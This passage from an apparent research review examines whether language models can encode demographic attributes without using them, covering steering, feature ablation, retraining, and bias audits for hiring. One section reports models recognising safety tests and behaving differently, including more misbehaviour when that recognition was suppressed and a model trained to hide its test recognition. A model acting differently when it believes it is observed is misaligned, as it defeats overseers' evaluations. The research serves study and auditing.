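Cyberey and colleagues found a related problem when they used a gender direction on a new task, filling in missing pronouns. Most sentences had a component on the female side, including many for which the model preferred "he", so removing that component could not correct the preference. The edit worked better after they subtracted the average activation across a sample of the new task's sentences.

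The linear model becomes inaccurate when an edit moves activations far outside their usual range. The edited model may then give invalid answers or reject everyone, so a small gap between groups is weak evidence that the edit worked unless acceptance rates and the share of valid answers stay near their original levels.

### Steering a model that recognises a test

Safety testing raises the same uncertainty about knowledge and use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic used steering to suppress features related to suspicious or fake content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

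If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, we can't tell from its silence alone whether it has stopped recognising tests or only stopped acting on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

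Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. Steering towards ordinary use reduced the symbol's frequency from 5.0% to 0.2% on a set of harmful requests, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU, whose questions look like exam questions. The symbol is an output, so even the drop to 0.2% doesn't prove that the model stopped recognising tests.

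*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models. The probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, but steering activations towards the test side made three of the four steered models mention tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only a modest effect on its behaviour.

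None of these experiments shows whether steering removed the model's recognition of the test or only the effect of that recognition on its behavior. It would help to ask the model, while the steering is on, whether it is in a test, but the question itself might prompt it to consider the possibility.

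## Removing the use of an attribute while keeping its recognition

Shan and Mueller edited Gemma-2-9B by switching off individual features found with a sparse autoencoder. They tested recognition by having the model label names, and also had it label professions by race and gender, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. An edit that changes the profession labels but not the name labels would stop one use of the attribute without removing the knowledge.

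### Features that respond and features that drive

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each direction v is a feature, its coefficient f measures how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the part the sum doesn't capture. Training penalises ε and the total activity, so most coefficients are zero on any one token. On "Emily", a feature for women's names might have a coefficient of 3, and ablating it would subtract 3v from the activation. The same edit changes nothing on a token where the feature is inactive, whereas affine editing moves almost every activation.

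Researchers label a feature by reading the text on which it is most active, and these labels can mislead. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature publicly labelled as being about vehicle repairs was active on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. Another feature was active on "African American" but also on mentions of cocaine and incarceration. The dictionary is also incomplete. In the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the reconstruction error ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and ablating features leaves any gender signal in ε intact.

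A feature that responds to an attribute does not necessarily affect the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the feature is active. The output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. In Gemma-2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while features with high input scores had little effect even when they looked relevant. So a feature that is active on "Emily" may have little effect on the salary.

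Correlation is also an unreliable way to choose which features to edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, so the paper suggests also choosing features that point in similar directions.

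### Names and professions in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller used 400 names, 50 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and 41 professions. Each prompt listed eight names or eight professions for the model to label. Another task asked for the education level that goes with each profession. They then chose features to ablate in four ways, starting from the top 100 per layer:

- attribution features, whose removal would most change the log-probability of the model's answer, as estimated from gradients;
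- correlation features, whose activity most closely tracks a demographic label;
- intersection features, which are on both lists;
- non-overlap features, which are only on the attribution list.

They set the chosen features to zero at the last token of the name or profession, just before the model wrote the label. To measure stereotyping, they compared the labels for each profession with an even split:

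KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c) / R(c)).

Here P(c) is the share of labels in category c, and R(c) is the reference share, which is 1/2 for each gender and 1/4 for each race. The result is 0 for an even split. The result is 1 for gender and 2 for race if the model always gives a profession the same label. The table shows the average over all professions when the features came from the name tasks.

| Features ablated | Race: name accuracy | Race: stereotyping | Gender: name accuracy | Gender: stereotyping |
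|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| Non-overlap | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

With attribution features, race stereotyping fell by 34.2% and name accuracy by 2.1% of its original value. Gender stereotyping fell by 6.1%, and name accuracy rose by 0.8%.

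Ablating the intersection features instead raised race stereotyping by 96%, and the model then gave most professions the same race nearly every time. Ablating correlation features from the race and profession task cut name accuracy from 94.9% to 81.1% and raised stereotyping by 11.1%.

For education, the reference was US labour statistics instead of an even split. Ablating attribution features increased the divergence from those statistics by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for many professions regardless of their requirements. Its answers for counsellors went from 75% Master's degrees to 86% Bachelor's degrees. Ablating correlation features, which had increased race stereotyping, reduced the education divergence by 30.7%. So a developer can't assume that a method that works for one attribute will work for another.

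### One signal or two

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition depend on independent mechanisms, but their gender result is weak evidence for this because so few answers changed. The model labelled each profession only eight times. If it called CEOs male all eight times and an edit changed one of those labels, the divergence would fall by 0.54, from 1 to 0.46, which is the drop Shan and Mueller report for CEOs. The divergence fell by the same amount for supervisors and by 0.59 for cooks, and it stayed the same for nearly all other professions. These three drops account for almost all of the 6.1% average reduction, so it could come from as few as three changed labels out of 328.

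The race result is more substantial. If one race received most of a profession's labels and the others shared the rest equally, a fall from 0.910 to 0.599 would mean its share dropped from about 78% to 68%. However, stereotyping fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

A single race signal could also produce this result. A name is usually much stronger evidence of race than a profession is, so an edit that weakened one shared signal could change many profession labels while leaving most name labels correct. This is harder to rule out because the reference is an even split, so a model that labelled professions at random would get a nearly perfect score. Ablating the same number of random features would help show how much of the reduction came from general disruption. The features with the highest attribution were active on dates, numbers and computer code.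 Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence, but they could also help it write a formatted list.

The result also depended on the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every race ablation reduced name accuracy and increased stereotyping. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, ablating attribution features reduced gender stereotyping by about 24% but race stereotyping by less than 4%, the reverse of the pattern in the larger model. Shan and Mueller could not repeat the ablations on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use.

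Better evidence that the edit reduces stereotyping comes from Winogender, a test in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of its 720 sentences, the pronoun conflicts with the profession's majority gender. Ablating attribution features raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 barely changed, from about 83% to 82%, a pattern that random answers would not produce. But all four methods raised accuracy on the conflicting sentences to at least 78.3%, including ablation of the intersection features, which had not reduced gender stereotyping in the word lists. The Winogender results therefore support feature ablation in general as a way to remove stereotypes more than they support any particular way of choosing features.

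### Professors, nurses and patients

Marks and colleagues used feature ablation to fix a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. They trained it on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this training set, so the labels didn't indicate which one the classifier should learn.

They found 67 features that mattered to the classifier's answers. A person inspected each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. The researchers ablated those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier did worst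 on.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, even though the researchers used no balanced labels to make the edit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results with a faster way of finding the features. Neither result shows that the model still recognizes the attribute after the edit. Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove because those features carried information about gender, so the edit may be closer to erasing that information while it is applied.

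Ahsan and Wallace found that a similar method worked on simple tasks but not on realistic ones. When they asked Gemma-2-2B to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Ablating a single feature for Black identity reduced this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. They then gave Gemma-2 models real hospital notes and standard medical scenarios, changed only the patient's stated race, and compared the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Ablating seven to nine race features changed that preference by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The ablation had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

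Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is mixed with clinical concepts in realistic notes, so removing it would also remove medical information. The choice of features may be another reason. They selected the race features using descriptions based on the text that activates them, and features chosen this way often have little effect on the output. Yet when they amplified the main feature, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. A feature can therefore change decisions when amplified even if the model barely relies on it in ordinary use.

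### Protecting factual gender in the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues tried to separate the two signals in advance. Their method, 2DAMA, edits the model's later MLP layers.

1. Run prompts about 219 professions that have no factual gender, and the same prompts about 13 pairs of gendered words such as "king" and "queen".
2. Split each layer's output into perpendicular dimensions, and measure how strongly each one varies with stereotypes and with factual gender.
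3. Remove the dimensions that vary with stereotypes, but keep those in which factual gender is much stronger.
4. Build the removal into the layer's weights.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while stereotypes were spread weakly over many. In the first edited layer, the method removed 712 dimensions and kept 12. Across the edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and kept 31% to 46% of the covariance with factual gender.

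The next table shows how much of each signal's original effect on the choice between "he" and "she" remained. "Plain" is the same edit without the protection in step 3.

| Model | Stereotype, plain | Fact, plain | Stereotype, 2DAMA | Fact, 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

The protected edit kept more factual gender information than the plain edit in every model, but it also kept more of the stereotype. It clearly widened the difference between the two only in Llama 2 13B. In the other models, a weaker version of the plain edit might have done as well. About half of the stereotype's effect remained after the removal of 99% of its covariance, so a large part of it probably reaches the answer through unedited layers or nonlinear signals.

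Translation is a more practical test of recognition, because German and Czech often require a gendered form of a profession. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and measured its reliance on stereotypes as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit them and sentences that contradict them. In German, this gap fell from 30.5 to 22.6 points, while the gap in accuracy between men and women barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.3. Without the protection, the gap between men and women rose to 10.0. In Czech, the stereotype gap fell from 26.3 to 18.0 points, but the gap between men and women grew from 2.1 to 14.6.

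### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also change only the last layer, whose weights turn activations into a decision. The earlier layers then still encode the attribute exactly as before.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) developed this method on pictures of land birds and water birds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so the network learned to rely on it. Its accuracy was 73.8% for the worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% for the worse-recognised type of bird when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds reached 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the originals.

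The networks had therefore learned to recognise birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain that layer on a small dataset in which background and bird are unrelated. A linear layer trained on such data gains little accuracy by using the background, even though a probe could still find it.

This is a very simple form of encoding without use. It requires data in which the attribute does not predict the label, and past hiring decisions may not meet that condition. The retrained model may also still rely partly on the attribute. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

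### When the bias returns

If an attribute stays in the activations, a later developer can train a new last layer that uses it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using several methods to reduce gender bias in the training data. Then they froze the model and retrained only the last layer on the original, biased data.

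The classifier's gender gap in each profession is the difference between how often it correctly identified women and men. The bias columns show how strongly that gap correlated with the share of women in the profession. Higher numbers in the gender column mean that a probe could extract gender from the activations more easily.

| Training data | Gender in activations | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
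|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women, by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies until the numbers were equal reduced bias more than any other method, but most of the bias returned after retraining. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial. The method in the last row looks more durable mainly because it had hardly reduced the bias.

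In another experiment, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the last layer on equal numbers of men and women. The correlation was just 0.15. All the debiasing was in the last layer, so it was superficial by their definition, but the result shows that a classifier can rely much less on gender while the activations still encode it. Whether the return of bias counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A company that leaves the whole classifier fixed can keep the benefit, but one that publishes the language model for others to retrain cannot promise that the benefit will last.

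Bias returned less strongly in another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped, which reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30. After retraining on the original data, the gap rose to 3.67, still well below the 6.07 of a retrained model that had never been trained on the swapped sentences.

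Later experiments suggest that the result depends on whether the edit stays in place during further training. Marks and colleagues kept the gender features ablated while retraining their classifier on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier did not go back to relying on gender. *GRADIEND* (2025), which tests a method for editing bias out of a model's weights, found that ordinary fine-tuning after the edit undid the improvement in GPT-2. Applying the edit after fine-tuning avoids this but sometimes slightly reduces performance on the task.

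### Fine-tuning with a concept ablated

A developer who knows that the training data are biased can instead try to stop the model from learning the bias. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept's direction from the activations during training, so the model can't reduce its errors by relying on that direction. The removal stops after training, so the model has access to the concept again.

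*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares concept ablation with the paper's own method, GRASP. The main test uses a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced such answers 4.0% of the time. Two versions of concept ablation reduced this to 0.5% and 2.4%, but the model's success at the intended coding task fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%.

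GRASP leaves the activations alone and restricts how the weights can change. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in the weight changes, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. Then it starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The aim is for the model to keep what it already represents along those directions without learning to rely on them more. After three passes through the data, GRASP eliminated the harmful answers and kept task success at 92.3%. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning writers. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 39.7% with GRASP.

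Neither test involved gender or race, and neither checked whether the model could still recognise the concept. GRASP also assumes that the unwanted pattern is surprising to the original model and therefore dominates the weight changes. That assumption may fail for gender, because a pretrained model already associates many professions with men or women. GRASP only limits new reliance, so it would leave those existing associations in place.

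Blocking one direction can also lead the model to learn the unwanted behaviour another way. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled examples to find the unwanted direction, harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model finding new directions for the same behaviour. Similarly, a language model that cannot use its gender direction while learning from biased hiring decisions could learn to rely on any of many proxies, such as hobbies or wording, and it would keep doing so after the developer restored the direction.

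## Which audits reveal remaining reliance

After editing or retraining a model, a developer has to check whether the attribute still affects its decisions, perhaps through a proxy the model learned in training. The simplest audits need only the model's answers, while others need its activations or weights.

### Swapping the name

A paired-name audit gives a model the same résumé under two different names. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in a 2004 paper, for which they sent employers identical résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If a model's answer changes more often when the name is changed than when the identical résumé is rerun, the model uses something about the name. To check that the model is using gender, the auditor can also swap one man's name for another's, which should change fewer answers.

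The average gap between groups can hide a model's reliance on a concept. If changing a woman's name to a man's on every application gets ten applicants an interview but makes ten others lose theirs, the average gap is zero even though twenty decisions changed. An audit should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap.

A null result is stronger evidence when the audit uses more résumés. If a swap changes a share d of n decisions, about equally in both directions, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly 1.96√(d/n). With 111 résumés and 5% of decisions changing, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, so the audit could not rule out a gap of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,900 résumés.

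An audit that asks only one question can mislead, because its result may not hold for another question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 real résumés to seven older models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They signalled gender with names or pronouns and asked in separate prompts how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Mistral had the widest gap, offering women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, although its gap across all industries was under 3 cents.

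### Dialect and other indirect cues

Names are also the cue that developers are most likely to have checked already. A model trained to treat Emily and Lakisha alike may still respond to how an applicant writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models respond to dialect. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English, and the same tweets in standard American English, into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because topics often differ between dialects. No prompt mentioned the speaker's race.

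Hofmann and colleagues found that language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved the openly stated stereotypes without clearly changing those triggered by dialect.

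The pattern persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, audited 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by both name and dialect. When asked whether someone was hireable, the models answered "yes" 3.1 percentage points more often with Black names than with White names, but 30.5 points less often when the same text was written in African American English. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models. A name audit alone would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed the much larger dialect penalty.

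The two figures are not directly comparable, because Törnberg put the names into 211 short biographies but tested hireability by dialect with only 15 pairs of self-introductions. He also systematically added dialect features to the self-introductions. A real cover letter would probably contain fewer, and Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more dialect features.

An employer might also argue that a model may consider dialect because writing standard English is a qualification rather than a proxy for race. Hofmann and colleagues tested part of this argument with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with noisy text. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard spelling and grammar could adequately explain the stereotypes. Törnberg compared only two dialects, so his results can't show whether the response was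 to race or to informal writing. The argument fails in a criminal trial anyway, because a defendant's grammar is not evidence of guilt.

The effect can also depend on whether the model sees one applicant or two. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model saw both versions together, though not consistently across Llama variants. Fine-tuning models to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits in separate ratings, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side ratings. A model that passes an audit of individual scores may therefore still be biased when it ranks a shortlist.

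Stating an attribute is a poor substitute for testing cues such as dialect, because the two can have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black, but almost none when the instruction was in African American English. The requests were for short texts on sensitive topics, so the result is not evidence about hiring.

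*Small Changes, Big Impact* showed that hobbies and volunteering can reveal gender too, and an auditor can't test every such cue. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a way to test many of them. Two models were instructed to rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, education levels and incomes, while preserving every fact. The researchers explored 2,000 complaints, settled on an analysis, and ran it once on 1,000 new ones, so they could not pick out whichever cue happened to show an effect. An auditor who copies this design should still check a sample of the rewrites, since a model may change facts despite the instruction.

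### Splitting a gap into routes

Swap tests hold the rest of the résumé fixed, so they don't show how much of the gap among real applicants comes from qualifications and how much from proxies. *PopResume* estimates both with 60,884 invented résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. The researchers took each applicant's gender, race, age, state and education from a US population survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running household study. Men and women in the dataset therefore differ in education and experience roughly as they do in the US population. The researchers drew first names based on gender and age, and surnames based on race, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

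Each model scored résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability for the job. The method splits the total effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and state count as proxies. Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the size of each effect can depend on which one the calculation switches first. *PopResume* averages the effect sizes from the two orders.

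The calculation uses averages that nobody can observe, such as the score men would get if they kept men's qualifications but had women's names and addresses. The researchers estimate these averages with two kinds of statistical model. One predicts the score from the applicant's details. The other predicts the applicant's group, and the researchers use those predictions to reweight the data. Combining the two reduces the error, because a mistake in one matters little if the other is accurate. The researchers fit both on four-fifths of the data, apply them to the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once. They resample the data 500 times to get a 95% interval for each effect, and count the effect as present if the interval excludes zero.

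The audit covered five jobs, two attributes and three formats (plain text, an image of the résumé, and an image with a photo), with four models for each combination, making 120 cases. In 80 cases, the résumé had no photo and did not state the attribute. A case can fit more than one of these patterns.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, with no photo or stated attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving no detectable total | 6 of 120 |
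| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Mistral 7B's scores for construction labourers are an example of cancellation. The estimated effect of being a man instead of a woman was

−2.429 (direct) + 0.242 (qualifications) + 2.428 (proxies) = 0.241.

The interval for the total ran from −0.046 to 0.575, which includes zero, so an audit of average scores would not have detected a gap. *PopResume* treats such cases as hidden discrimination. On that interpretation, the model lowered men's scores because they were men and raised them by almost exactly the same amount because of their names and states.

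A simpler explanation is that the method divided one small effect wrongly among its three terms. The résumé never states the applicant's gender, and under the rules that generate the text, gender changes nothing once name, state, education, experience and age are fixed. The true direct effect in a résumé without a photo should therefore be zero. Anything the model infers about gender must come from cues such as the first name, so its effect belongs in the other two terms.

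The direct effects may come from the way the researchers grouped the data. To keep the estimates stable, they replaced each first name with labels for its typical gender and age. A name counted as male or female if more than 75% of people with that name are of that gender, and as neutral otherwise. They also grouped the states into four regions and the seven levels of education into three. Any gender-related difference within a group can then appear as a direct effect. For example, associate's and bachelor's degrees are in the same group. Suppose a model gives 5 extra points for a bachelor's degree, and 80% of the women in that group have one, compared with 60% of the men. The women would score 1 point higher on average, and the method would attribute that point to gender, although the model responded only to the degree.

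The split is even less certain because few men have typically female names. With little data on what happens when gender and name disagree, the estimation can attribute the same points to either one, so an error that raises the direct effect lowers the proxy effect. If such errors were common, the two estimates would often have opposite signs. They do in 33 of the 49 cases with a direct effect, compared with about 25 expected if the signs were unrelated.

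Adding the direct and proxy effects avoids much of this problem. In the Mistral example, the sum is −0.001, which suggests that gender cues made almost no difference on average. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the method on models with a known, deliberately added bias, which would show whether it assigns effects to the right routes.

A photo does create a direct route, because it shows gender without the measured cues. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect of gender in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction labourers, InternVL2-8B's direct effect rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points in favour of men. The photos came from an image generator and may also have differed in details such as hairstyle or glasses, but a change this large is much harder to attribute to grouping.

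*PopResume* also can't reproduce the contrast between names like Emily and Lakisha, which paired-name audits can test. Its first names depend only on gender and age, so they carry no separate information about race.

### Competence scores inside the model

A model might also represent two groups differently without treating them differently. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They averaged the activations for statements typical of experts, did the same for novices, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for competence. An activation's component along that direction is its competence score.

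The models then answered 2,000 work-related questions with the user's gender, race or income added. The competence scores differed between groups. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income.

In a separate hiring task with 111 résumés for an IT job, Gemma-2-2B hired 49.6% of applicants without steering, 74.6% when steered along the competence direction towards expertise, and 24.8% when steered away from expertise. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that internal signals that influence hiring differ between groups even where hiring rates do not.

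Their hiring data don't clearly support this. The paper's appendix reports no significant group differences in the competence scores either. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages for Black and White men and women all fell between 34.91 and 35.07. The study therefore shows that demographic details change the competence score when the model answers questions, and that large changes to the score affect hiring, but it doesn't show both effects in the same task.

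The differences in the question task could be residual reliance or unused encoding. They are residual reliance if the natural gap between groups changes the answer, even slightly. They are unused encoding if later layers respond only to much larger changes, or if the competence direction merely overlaps with the directions for race and gender. Steering can't distinguish these cases because it goes far beyond the natural gap. In the question task, Fuentes and Mueller steered Gemma-2-2B by five times the difference between expert and novice statements.

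A real effect might be too small for the hiring test to detect. Suppose steering by 10 units raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, and men's competence scores are 0.1 units higher than women's. If the effect is proportional, the gap would raise men's hiring rate by only a quarter of a point. A more sensitive test would patch the competence score from Ryan's run into Emily's and measure the change in the log-odds of "yes". A change would show that the model relies on the difference. Because the test covers only one direction at one layer and token, finding no change would not rule out reliance elsewhere.

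Probes also can't show whether a model still relies on a concept, even when the attacker using them knows the task label, because they measure whether the concept is encoded, not whether the model uses it.

### Retraining the edited model

In a retraining audit, the auditor fine-tunes the edited model, or only its last layer, and then repeats the paired tests. Fuentes and Mueller point to earlier studies in which fine-tuning brought back behaviour that developers had trained out of a model, and suggest that hidden biases could return in the same way. Orgad and colleagues had already seen hidden bias return when they retrained a profession classifier's last layer on biased data.

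If bias returns after retraining, that doesn't show the model was using the attribute before, because retraining can teach it to use what it had only encoded. An edit that preserves knowledge while preventing its use may therefore fail an audit that retrains the model and checks for bias.

The result would be easier to interpret if gender did not predict the decision in the training data. If the bias still returns after training on such data, the edit probably suppressed the old reliance without removing it. If it returns only after training on biased data, the model may have learned it from that data. If it does not return, that result applies only to the training data and amount of training that the auditor tried.

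### How the wording of a test changes the result

Most of these audits depend on a prompt, and small changes to a prompt can alter the measured bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models used for people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an instruction of the kind common in bias tests. To compare two prompts, they calculated

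½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each pronoun g under the two prompts. If "he", "she" and "they" go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 20% and 60%, the result is 0.5. Most of the models averaged about 0.5, though Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. Prompts that resembled a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

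They don't conclude that the models recognised a test. Discussions of gender in the training data may contain different pronouns from other text, and a model could learn that pattern without recognising a test. Either way, a low bias score on a prompt that mentions gender or fairness is weak evidence of how the model will behave when an employer's prompt mentions neither. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite problem in hiring, where racial gaps that were small with simple prompts grew when the prompts included realistic company details.

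Naming a group has an unpredictable effect on bias. Hofmann and colleagues found more positive stereotypes when they asked about African Americans openly, but Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling a tweet's dialect made the bias worse.

The choice of measure also affects how much reliance an audit detects. Gao and Kreiss saw larger shifts when they counted the pronouns models wrote than when they compared probabilities, because a small change in probability can reverse the top choice. A hiring audit should report both the model's decisions, which affect applicants, and its probabilities, which can reveal reliance that has not yet changed a decision.

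### The smallest set of audits

A developer who claims that a model knows an attribute but does not use it has to specify the model, the edit, the decision and the prompts. These studies suggest that three audits, all run with the edit on, would be enough to support the claim for what was specified.

1. Test recognition by asking the model to name the attribute or choose the right pronoun, ideally in the same run as the decision. Otherwise, an unchanged decision might mean only that the edit erased the attribute.
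2. Run paired tests with the employer's own prompts. Swap names and at least one kind of indirect cue, such as dialect or hobbies, and include side-by-side comparisons if the employer ranks applicants. Decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, and use enough résumés to rule out a larger one.
3. Copy the attribute's signal between runs at its natural strength, in both directions. This should change the answer to the recognition question but leave the decision the same.

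The recognition question in the third audit checks the method. If copying the signal changes neither answer, the auditor has probably copied the wrong thing. The paired tests are still necessary because the model may hold a second signal elsewhere. Without access to the activations, an auditor can conclude only that the tested cues don't change the decision.

Path-specific analysis is needed when a gap remains among real applicants and someone has to decide whether its causes are acceptable. A retraining audit is needed if anyone will train the model further.

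| Audit | What goes in | Positive result | Null result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired names | The same résumé under different names | The name changes the decision | No effect larger than the margin of error for these names and prompts | Other cues, other questions |
| Indirect cues | The same content with a different dialect, hobbies or style | The cue changes the decision, though perhaps not because of race or gender | No detectable effect of the tested cues | Untested cues, ranking if the model scores applicants separately |
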